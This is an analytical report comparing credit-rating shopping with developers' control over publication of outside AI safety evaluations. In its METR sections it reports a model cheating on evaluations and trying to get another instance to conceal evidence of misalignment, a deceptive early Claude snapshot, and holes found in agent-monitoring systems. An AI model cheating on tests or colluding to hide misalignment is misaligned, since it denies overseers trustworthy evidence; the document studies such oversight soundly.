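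For example, suppose a high-quality product is worth 100 to buyers and a low-quality one 40, the two are equally likely, and the delay after a rejection costs the seller a tenth of the price. If every seller went to the easier certifier, its approval would be worth 70. But if rejections were secret, a seller would do better by trying the demanding certifier first, getting 100 if it succeeded and 63 if it failed, or 81.5 on average. Once every seller does this, buyers know that the easier certificate means a rejection and pay only 40, which leaves the seller 36 after the delay. Sellers then average 68, less than the 70 they would get if they all went straight to the easier certifier.

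If rejections become public, a seller that fails gets 36 after the delay, and trying the demanding certifier first averages 68. Going straight to the easier one is worth 70, so every seller does that. Sellers are slightly better off because they avoid the delay, but buyers can no longer tell high-quality products from low-quality ones because all the products carry the same certificate.

Farhi and colleagues find more generally that making rejections public never hurts sellers and sometimes helps them, while it can help or hurt buyers. They also find that demanding certifiers would not agree among themselves to reveal rejections, because doing so would make them less attractive to sellers.

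If this happened with AI, a rule that exposed every engagement could drive developers away from the strictest evaluators. Readers would see more of the engagements that took place but learn less from them. But the certification model may fit AI poorly. Its sellers need at least the easier certificate to sell anything, whereas a developer can often release an AI model with no outside evaluation. The easier certifier also gives only a pass, while an evaluator's report can describe an AI model in detail, so a less strict evaluator's report could still distinguish good models from bad ones. The effect would be strongest where customers or regulators treat any outside evaluation as good enough.

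### Readers who ignore silence

Unravelling also requires readers to notice silence and draw the right conclusion. Bolton and colleagues' trusting investors instead keep their original opinion when they see no rating. Suppose half of an AI developer's readers do the same and value any silent developer at 0.5. The developer cares about the average estimate across all its readers.

Even if engagements are visible, a third of tested developers now stay silent. Attentive readers value the silent developers at 1/6 and inattentive ones value them at 1/2, for an average of 1/3, so a developer with a score below 1/3 gains by withholding it. If engagements are hidden and p is 3/4, about 42% of tested developers stay silent. Visibility therefore brings out only about a fifth of the results that developers would otherwise hide, because so many readers are inattentive. Attentive readers gain more than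 this suggests, since they can now tell that a silent tested developer did badly.

A duty to publish the result would help inattentive readers more than the visibility rule would, provided they read it, but it would also discourage testing more. Under the visibility rule with half the readers inattentive, a tested developer averages 5/9 and an untested one 1/2, so a cheap test is still worth taking. If developers had to publish every result, testing would not give them this advantage.

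A developer may have a further reason for silence if publishing would alert readers to a risk they had never considered. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) find in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* that a monopolist is less likely to disclose when more of its customers are unaware of a product's possible bad effects. It discloses more when it can target customers who already know about the risk. A developer might similarly share a poor result with a cautious corporate client and leave it out of the system card. Farhi and colleagues also say that naive buyers would strengthen the case for making rejections public.

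### When testing is compulsory

If every developer must take a particular test and readers know it, p is 1. Attentive readers, at least, will then infer a bad result from silence. The developer can't avoid this by leaving the model untested, so the deterrence objection doesn't apply to that test. Inattentive readers would still need to see the result itself.

Compulsory testing can be wasteful, however. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, society gains from an investigation only if the information is worth more than it costs to get, and that cost varies from firm to firm. Requiring every firm to investigate could therefore force some to spend more than the information is worth.

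The requirement would also have to specify the test. According to *Test Design*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A developer free to choose its test might choose one that almost every model passes. If the developer could take the required test with several evaluators and submit only the result it preferred, readers would again see only the best of an unknown number of scores.

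Assigning evaluators to developers would stop developers from choosing their own. Farhi and colleagues attribute the secrecy about rejections to sellers choosing their certifiers, and find that it would persist even if buyers paid for certification. On that reasoning, an evaluator funded entirely by donations would still have a reason to keep unwelcome findings quiet if developers could take their models elsewhere.

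## What credit-rating data show about shopping

Dropped ratings usually stay unpublished, so researchers look for signs of shopping in the ratings that issuers did publish. One common test compares bonds with one published rating to bonds with the same grade from two agencies. If issuers are hiding bad opinions, the bonds with one rating should do worse.

### Mortgage bonds with a single rating

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) applied this test to 30,499 tranches, or layers, of securitisations. Most were mortgage or home-equity bonds, and all had gone into the pools behind 534 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securitisations built from other bonds and loans. They compared each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008.

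Among tranches of the same broad type and year, those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, which is consistent with shopping. For tranches that started at AAA, the estimate was 13.8 points in one version of the analysis and a statistically insignificant 7.7 points in another. The raw figures seem to show the opposite, since agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. But issuers may have needed more ratings to sell riskier or more complex securities, which could explain that pattern.

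S&P supplied about 70% of the single ratings, and tranches with only an S&P rating were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt had assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made the deals look safer. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. An analyst at the bank Nomura thought this probably reflected shopping, but the agencies published their criteria, so an issuer could also have picked S&P without asking another agency for an opinion.

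Benmelech and Dlugosz could not see whether a second agency had ever looked at a tranche. Their comparison controls for year and broad type of security, but not for the quality of the loans within a type. For example, an issuer short of money might buy only one rating and also have weaker loans.

Even if shopping explains the whole 6.1-point gap, it accounts for only about 113 of the 4,938 downgrades in the sample, because only 1,858 tranches had a single rating. This estimate leaves out any shopping among tranches with two or three ratings, which could matter a good deal. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team that rated CDOs of mortgage bonds and similar securities, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about a questionable deal that he refused. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. A study that used the number of ratings to detect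 shopping would have grouped that deal with those less likely to have been shopped.

### CDOs and the case for catering

Kolchinsky's account appears in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013), which studied the CDOs themselves and got the opposite result from Benmelech and Dlugosz. Using 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, it compared deals rated by both Moody's and S&P with deals rated by only one of them.

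Deals rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than deals rated by only one of them. The odds of an event of default, which can be anything from failing an interest-coverage test to missing a payment, were 0.28 times as high for deals with one of the two ratings as for deals with both. The ratio was 0.37 after adjusting for how risky investors had thought the deals were. S&P also downgraded deals less severely when it had rated them without Moody's. Deals that Moody's had rated without S&P showed no clear difference in downgrades after the same adjustment.

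The two studies may disagree partly because of timing. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data end in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010 and also had a measure of failure that didn't depend on the agencies' opinions. The studies also covered different securities. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at CDOs backed by the kinds of securities in the earlier study, they still found that deals with both ratings did worse. But those were CDOs rather than the bonds inside them, and shopping may have been more common for the bonds.

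To find out why a second rating offered so little reassurance, Griffin and colleagues collected the assumptions each agency used in its model for 716 CDOs. These assumptions determine how much of a deal can be rated AAA. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57.2%. When the researchers ran both agencies' assumptions through the same model, the size of the AAA portion differed by 10.5%.

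Investors saw almost none of this disagreement. In the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% by value received AAA from both. The agencies had reduced their differences by adjusting their model results. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P typically allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's model allowed 10% more, Moody's allowed about 3.5% more than its own model did.

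Larger adjustments to an agency's model results predicted later downgrades. If the adjustments had honestly reflected information the model left out, the adjusted deals should have held up well. The agency that had started with the harsher view of a deal's assets also tended to downgrade it further. These findings are good evidence of catering, although Griffin and colleagues warn that their regressions only approximate how the agencies responded to each other.

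Those model assumptions are the closest thing in these studies to an agency's unpublished first opinion. But they come from monitoring reports issued after the sale, in some cases up to a year later, and the researchers had to reconstruct Moody's model results themselves. All 716 deals had ratings from both agencies, so the sample can't show how often issuers dropped one.

According to Griffin and colleagues, an underwriter (the bank arranging the sale) could tell one agency about the other's preliminary view, and could pay a small fee to break a contract and keep an unwelcome rating hidden. If the threat of this made the stricter agency give way, there would be no dropped rating to find.

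Agencies may also cater to clients they already have. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating, and finds that agencies downgrade less often when a downgrade would cost the borrower more. It treats shopping for the initial rating as a separate source of bias.

### Corporate bonds and generous agencies

The best evidence that issuers select their raters comes from Kronlund's study of corporate bonds. He measured how generous each agency had been to a firm compared with the other agencies, rather than counting ratings. These differences persist. According to his *Internet Appendix for “Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?”*, 76% to 81% of the agencies that were generous to a firm in one year had also been generous to it the year before.

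Kronlund found that if the firm's next bond had a single rating, the most generous agency was 18.2 percentage points more likely than the harshest to have provided it, or 11.5 points after allowing for changes in each agency's overall popularity. If the bond had two ratings, the difference was two or three points and not statistically significant.

A weak firm or a complicated bond can't produce this pattern by itself, because the method compares agencies' views of the same issuer. But some innocent reasons for hiring an agency may coincide with a generous view, such as having an analyst who knows the firm's business unusually well. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, consider two other motives for buying several ratings: giving investors more information and meeting regulatory requirements. Kronlund's comparison also can't show whether the generous agency was sincerely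 optimistic or was catering to the firm.

Kronlund also could not see which agencies an issuer had consulted. A finance director who knows from earlier bonds that one agency rates generously can go straight to that agency and never have a bad rating to withhold.

Some unfavourable ratings did become public, but Kronlund found that issuers often delayed them until after the bond was sold. On the same bond, an S&P rating that arrived after the sale was 0.06 to 0.31 of a notch lower, depending on the controls. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−. The average difference was therefore small, but the first buyers had to decide without the less favourable opinion.

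These results suggest that counting a bond's ratings is a poor way to detect shopping. In Kronlund's data, the number of ratings did not predict whether a bond would default within five years, but bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default.

Kronlund also found that buyers demanded higher yields on bonds with upward-biased ratings, as we would expect of investors who understand shopping. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* finds higher yields where the rating an issuer paid for is more positive than one that investors paid for. Corporate bond buyers therefore seem to discount favourable ratings somewhat.

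CDO buyers were also suspicious of deals with only one AAA rating. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more yield on AAA debt that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated, although those deals turned out safer on average. Griffin and colleagues calculate that even 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times the fee for a rating. Issuers therefore had good reason to get a second AAA rating, whether or not it gave investors useful information about the bond.

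### Private ratings of insurers' investments

Recent research examines American life insurers, which own a growing number of bonds with private letter ratings. An agency gives these ratings confidentially to the issuer or a small group of investors. The insurer reports the rating to its regulator, and unlike a preliminary rating that an issuer has dropped, it determines how much capital the insurer must hold in case the bond fails.

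An insurer can hold less capital against a bond with a high rating, so it may be happy to buy a risky bond whose rating is too high. The regulator and the policyholders have more reason to worry, because the rating might mislead them. In late 2025, Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* reported that Colm Kelleher, the chair of the bank UBS, had accused insurers of ratings shopping.

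Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, examined 284,676 bonds held by 772 life insurers. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, the share of the insurers' bonds with private ratings rose from about 5% to 10.4%. Comparing bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter, and allowing for features such as maturity, the researchers found that the capital charge (the percentage of a bond's value that the insurer must cover) was about 1.9 percentage points lower for privately rated bonds. The charge also fell when a bond switched from a public to a private rating.

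A gap of 1.9 points is very large for a safe bond, since the entire charge for a bond rated A− was only 1.02% after a 2021 reform. Riskier bonds, which have much higher charges, probably raise the average a lot.

The reform helps explain why insurers wanted these ratings. Regulators replaced six broad rating categories with 20 narrower ones, ending a system in which AAA and A− bonds carried the same capital charge. Insurers whose existing bonds became more expensive to hold then bought more privately rated bonds. Their portfolios looked safer on paper, but about half of the improvement disappeared when Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for inflated private ratings.

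Privately rated bonds also yielded about 0.95 percentage points more than other bonds with the same grade. Some of that difference could compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, rather than for a higher risk of default. Drexler and Polacek (2026) separate the two effects in *Market Knows Best* and still estimate that privately rated bonds carry additional risk.

A third study, *Rating Without Market Discipline* by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). Losses were rare in both groups, at below 1%. Li, Oh and Ricciardi inferred from the difference that private ratings were roughly two to three notches too high.

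Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object to that inference on behalf of KBRA, one of the agencies that dominate private ratings. They point out that the study counts accounting write-downs rather than defaults and weights them equally regardless of size. Its strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, yet it applies a two-notch correction to all privately rated holdings. Even with that correction, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5% of what they have.

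KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection about riskier bonds is serious and fits the size of the gap that Gschossmann and colleagues found. The objection weakens the case for inflation across all private ratings more than the case for inflation among the riskier ones. Cox and colleagues also note that the data don't identify which agency rated each bond. The study therefore can't show whether insurers or issuers were choosing lenient agencies.

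### Comparisons with a regulator's own assessments

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance regulators in the US, has an office that assesses some bonds itself, giving researchers a second opinion from a body that the issuer doesn't choose. In a 2024 report, the NAIC looked at 109 securities that had moved to private ratings in 2023. Nearly all had a higher private rating than the office had given them, by 2.74 notches on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

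The NAIC (2025) later removed the report from its website, saying that it needed editorial work to clarify the analysis and that readers could misconstrue it. KBRA objected that the 109 securities were a small part of the 8,152 with private ratings. Possible selection bias is a bigger problem than the sample's size. If insurers moved a bond to a private rating when they expected a better grade, the bonds that moved would show an unusually large gap, and 2.74 notches would overstate the inflation in private ratings generally.

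On that reading, though, the sample may be unusually good evidence of selection, because it shows both the less favourable opinion and the one that replaced it. But it doesn't record shopping among agencies, because the less favourable opinion came from a regulator's office, which may simply be stricter than the agencies.

More comparisons of this kind may follow. According to its 2026 minutes, the NAIC can now challenge the ratings insurers use. Its office analyses the bond and can ask for the rating to be disregarded if the two assessments differ by at least three notches, so a rating that was two notches too high would still be accepted.

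### How common shopping is and how much it inflates ratings

Kronlund's results allow a rough estimate of shopping for corporate bond ratings. The estimate assumes that some issuers of single-rated bonds always choose the agency most generous to them, and the rest choose without regard to generosity. The share of issuers in the first group then equals the most generous agency's chance of being hired minus the harshest agency's chance. That share is between 12% and 18% on Kronlund's figures. Single-rated bonds made up about a sixth of his observations, so this kind of selection would affect about 2% to 3% of the sample.

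The true number of issuers that hid a bad preliminary rating could be lower than the estimate, since some of the issuers counted may have gone straight to the generous agency. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out bonds with two or three ratings. Theoretical models predict the most shopping for securitisations before the financial crisis, but even a rough estimate is hard to justify there because the two main studies disagree about whether a single rating was a bad sign.

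The size of the inflation is just as uncertain. The delayed S&P ratings suggest that the opinions early buyers of corporate bonds missed were lower by less than a third of a notch on average. The effect estimated for private ratings is much larger, at two or three notches, but it could come from shopping, catering or agencies that are sincerely more lenient. None of these studies had data on the preliminary ratings. Separating the three explanations would require the agencies' records of every deal they looked at, including those they were never hired to rate.

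## What AI developers let evaluators publish

Researchers who study credit ratings have to infer the unpublished preliminary ratings from the published ones. For AI evaluations, some contract terms are public, and evaluators sometimes describe how a developer reviewed their reports. These sources make it fairly clear who can block a result's publication, but it is much harder to find out how often anyone has done so.

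### OpenAI's publication terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One clause lets an assessor use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and doesn't disclose confidential information. The assessor can publish only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing.

In these contracts, confidential information includes whatever the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, as well as the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. The assessor therefore can't disclose any terms that OpenAI hasn't made public.

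In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and a researcher may publish non-commercial results from a version generally available to the public. But the excerpts use different names for the parties ("Supplier" in some places, "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" in another), so they probably come from more than one kind of contract. An evaluator that signed a different kind may not have these exceptions to confidentiality.

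A developer has much less control once a model is on sale, but it still controls what customers never see, such as early snapshots, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning and records of internal incidents. These can reveal more about risk than the product itself. For example, a version without safeguards gives a better idea of what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts can prevent mistakes, but if an evaluator and OpenAI disagree about whether a statement is accurate, under these terms OpenAI decides. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular as examples of work published after its review. It does not say whether it has ever refused approval.

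### Whether a developer can withdraw unnoticed

If OpenAI engaged an evaluator to test an unreleased model, saw poor early results and ended the work, the evaluator's partial results would be confidential work product. The published excerpts don't cover early termination, and they don't require either side to announce that testing took place.

It is less clear whether the evaluator could say that it had tested a model. The excerpts make the contract's terms confidential but don't mention whether its existence is. They also make confidential the information about OpenAI's products that the evaluator gains through the work, which probably includes the existence of an unannounced model. The evaluator could test the public version if OpenAI later released the model, but if OpenAI shelved it, readers might learn nothing until the two-year limit expired, assuming the evaluator's contract had one.

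Developers had a similar choice under a government arrangement. Scale, a company that tests AI models, announced that it had become an independent evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed. Developers could test with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could keep poor results from the government as well as the public. Scale argued that its approach would reduce barriers to voluntary testing. This is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which more firms investigate their products if they can withhold unfavourable findings.

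METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with, but the list doesn't show how many models each company submitted or whether any of them ended the work early.

A developer could therefore probably withdraw from an evaluation without its participation becoming known, unless a non-public term in its contract requires disclosure. This conclusion is based on what the terms allow and doesn't show that any developer has done so.

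### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had to approve METR's June 2026 report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's communications and legal staff would check the report for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI's approval would not cover METR's conclusions about safety or risk.

OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information went further than this informal understanding, and some of METR's main judgements relied on such information. The cheating made METR's own measurements of the model's abilities unreliable, so METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

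METR also relied on OpenAI's reports of internal incidents. In some of these, the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such behaviour, because this suggested the company would also notice worse behaviour. If METR had found the incidents alarming, OpenAI would have had the right to keep that conclusion out of the report, at least while the incidents were not public.

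Readers cannot independently verify METR's statement that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. There is no particular reason to doubt it, because the published text includes findings that OpenAI probably would not have chosen to publicize. For example, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

However, METR's statement covers only changes made in response to the review. An evaluator that expects a developer's lawyers to read its draft may leave things out beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of this kind of pressure, which arises because evaluators need developers' goodwill to get access to future models. METR cautions that its evaluation isn't robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

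METR had even less freedom in its early work. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 post, it tested GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. OpenAI did publish some information in the GPT-4 system card, including that the evaluators had not tested the final version and had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). Evaluators can now publish much more under their own names, but they still need OpenAI's approval.

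### How METR judges Anthropic's redactions

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted version, and asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses how much Anthropic redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against transparency, and whether the redacted material affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small and covered topics such as training methods and the filtering of training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. It also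 confirmed that the public text marked every redaction.

Only a few of the redactions affected METR's assessment. They concerned how much more computing power Anthropic had put into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic at least told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

This is much better for readers than an unmarked omission, because they know where something is missing and roughly what it concerns, and someone who has read the missing material has told them whether it matters. But METR can only judge the material it receives. It was also bound by a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text. According to METR, Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review.

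METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. This is a definite case of withheld evidence, although the evidence is Anthropic's answers rather than METR's own findings.

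METR's published account includes an awkward correction by Anthropic. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check other answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication.

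The review also mentions that METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. This suggests that confidentiality can stop evaluators from sharing results with each other as well as from publishing them. Two evaluators might each find a small warning sign in the same model and never learn what the other found.

Private exchanges before publication can also hide criticism from readers. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. Such corrections are a good reason for early review, but they leave readers knowing little about what an outside reviewer thought of the developer's first version.

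METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the version completed on 11 February 2026 and the other a revised version from 3 March. It recommends the first because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR found weak reasoning in several places and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

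METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its conclusion therefore rested partly on evidence nobody had when the model was released. Later reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also took time. METR's *Updates* page dates them 20 October and 5 November. These delays may simply reflect the work involved, but customers have to decide whether to use a model before they can read the outside opinion.

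### Confidential contracts and the AEF-1 standard

OpenAI's excerpts are unusual because contracts of this kind are normally secret. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and others, reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their own confidential contracts. The public and regulators rarely see what these contracts say about scope, access or publication rights. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, and the paper relies on their direct experience where published sources are lacking. They are well placed to know, but outsiders can't check how many contracts the finding is based on.

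The paper also found that developers sometimes don't name the evaluators they use. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, and readers usually can't tell whether those evaluators are free to discuss their work. METR lists Google DeepMind among its past partners, so an evaluator may sometimes name a developer that hasn't named it. Anonymity makes selective release harder to detect, because readers can't ask an unknown evaluator whether the summary is fair.

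In December 2025, evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum, which is trying to establish shared standards. Its eight founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and none is a leading AI developer. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote its first standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Common minimum conditions could help evaluators jointly refuse terms that each would find hard to refuse alone. Such a standard would limit selective release only if developers accepted it and it either protected publication or made engagements visible.

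*Frontier AI Auditing* called AEF-1 an initial statement and said standards in the field were at an early stage. There has been little sign of a settled standard since. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, still cites version 1 of AEF-1, dated 4 December 2025.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) is still recommending what agreements between developers and evaluators should contain, including safeguards for independence. It warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. In a later dispute, an evaluator that has had to delete its notes may be unable to prove that it ever had an unfavourable result. A copy held in escrow (by a neutral third party) would preserve the evidence, and the paper mentions escrow as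 one possible term.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The clearest numbers on unpublished AI test results come from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popular vote. Anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, the odds that model A beats model B are 10 to the power of (A's score − B's score)/400, so a 100-point lead means A wins about 64% of the time.

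In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models not yet public, they collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta.

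Companies did not have to publish the scores of these private variants, so a company could test many, release the one that voters liked best and not mention the rest, much as an issuer can collect preliminary ratings and publish the highest. The NeurIPS version of the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the figure of 27 private variants, which it attributes to "one provider".

But Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores. They established that companies did a lot of testing without publishing the results, and that the rules allowed companies to publish only their best result. They couldn't establish that Meta's unpublished variants had scored worse than the one it released, or that Meta had based its choice on the scores.

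The researchers ran their own experiment to estimate how much a developer might gain by choosing which score to publish. Most of them worked for the AI company Cohere, which also submits models to Arena, or for its research arm. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

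### Arena's objections

Arena correctly replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. If the reported margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points by chance, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company could use these chance differences to raise its score. Entering two identical copies and keeping the higher score would add about six points on average, and entering 27 would add about 22.

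Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This is lower than 22 points mainly because more votes make each score more precise. Arena also points out that votes keep coming in after release, and these later votes are not selected. If it pooled all votes equally, an 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall to about one point after another 30,000 votes.

A larger disagreement concerns variants that really differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to argue that selection could produce large gains, though it gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen, and that the simulation didn't use the Bradley-Terry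 model. A later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses that model, but the size of the gain still depends on how different the simulated variants are.

To separate luck from real differences, suppose the true scores of a company's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each score is measured with a standard error of 11 points, and the company releases the variant with the highest measured score.

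| Variants tested | Average gain in measured score | Part from a better variant | Part from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 27 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 50 | 51 | 39 | 12 |

Later votes would remove the part of the gain due to luck but not the rest. Arena sees the remaining gain as a sign that the benchmark works as intended, because it has helped the company find its best model. That is a fair answer if readers care about voters' preferences, but it is less convincing if they take the ranking as a measure of general quality, since the company may only have found the variant whose style voters prefer.

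Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, not the highest score from testing. The programmer Simon Willison found this unsatisfying, because a company can still release whichever model scored highest. He added that withholding the other scores hides useful information about how consistently a company builds good models.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues write that Arena had an unstated policy known to only a few providers, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It says that since the start of 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image models, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. An open policy is fairer to competitors, but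 it doesn't tell readers how many variants a provider tested to get a particular score.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. Under Arena's more modest preliminary plans, a company that had tested more than ten models in parallel before release would have its score marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This would reduce the effect of luck, but the company's other scores would remain unpublished.

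### Why a popularity ranking is weak evidence about safety evaluations

A company can enter another variant on Arena with little effort because the public does the testing. Many safety evaluations take far more labour. For example, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. Repeating an exercise of that length for 27 variants would take one person about a year and a half. Automated safety tests are much easier to repeat, so the Arena case is a better guide to them.

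It is also harder to say which safety results a developer would want to hide. Every developer on Arena wants a high score, but a high score on a hacking test may worry regulators while attracting customers who need a capable security tool. A developer might prefer to publish that score, or might prefer a weaker result that supports a claim of low risk. Preferences about deception results are easier to predict, since few customers want a model that deceives them.

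If a chatbot variant scores badly on Arena and the company never releases it, users lose little by not knowing. A safety problem in an unreleased variant can matter more, because the released model may share that variant's training and the company may use the variant internally.

Developers can also use data from private tests to train their models. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena's test prompts they received rose from 5.9% when they tested one variant to 19.4% when they tested three. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, so the gain may not carry over to its own ranking. Still, a developer that sees an evaluator's questions during repeated safety tests could train its model to do well on them without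 making it much safer in general.

The Arena case is therefore useful mainly as evidence about incentives and visibility. At least one large developer tested dozens of variants, as the platform allowed, and readers of the ranking did not see how many. Arena's data can't show whether developers treat safety evaluations the same way.

### Unfavourable findings that were published

Developers allow some unwelcome safety results to be published. OpenAI approved METR's account of cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic left METR's criticisms of its reports unchanged. Apollo Research's finding that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 was unusually deceptive also became public.

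Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders look for faults in the internal monitoring meant to catch AI agents that misbehave. In March 2026, METR announced that it had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. In October it reported others in OpenAI's systems, after a three-week exercise with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Customers could not have discovered these faults by testing a public model, so the companies could probably have kept them private with little risk of exposure.

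When outside reviewers criticised its methods for testing gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It could have appeared to satisfy its reviewers by reporting only the changes it made.

These cases are good evidence that developers often do not use their power to block a report, but weaker evidence about the results they would most want to block. METR criticised the models or the developers' reasoning in its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, but did not conclude that the risk of catastrophe was high. Apollo's most serious finding about Opus 4 concerned an early snapshot of the model.

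A harder test of whether developers allow publication would come if an evaluator concluded, from confidential information, that a model already on sale was too dangerous. METR's accounts of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe METR reaching such a conclusion or either company stopping it from publishing one. If a developer had blocked such a report from another evaluator, the contract might also prevent that evaluator from disclosing the block.

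## Where the comparison with credit ratings holds and where it fails

The case for treating AI evaluations like credit ratings has five premises: several assessors could judge the same thing, the client sees each result before readers do, the client can stop publication, outsiders can't tell which assessors the client has engaged, and a harsh assessor risks losing future work. For commissioned AI evaluations, one of these premises holds fully and the other four hold partly.

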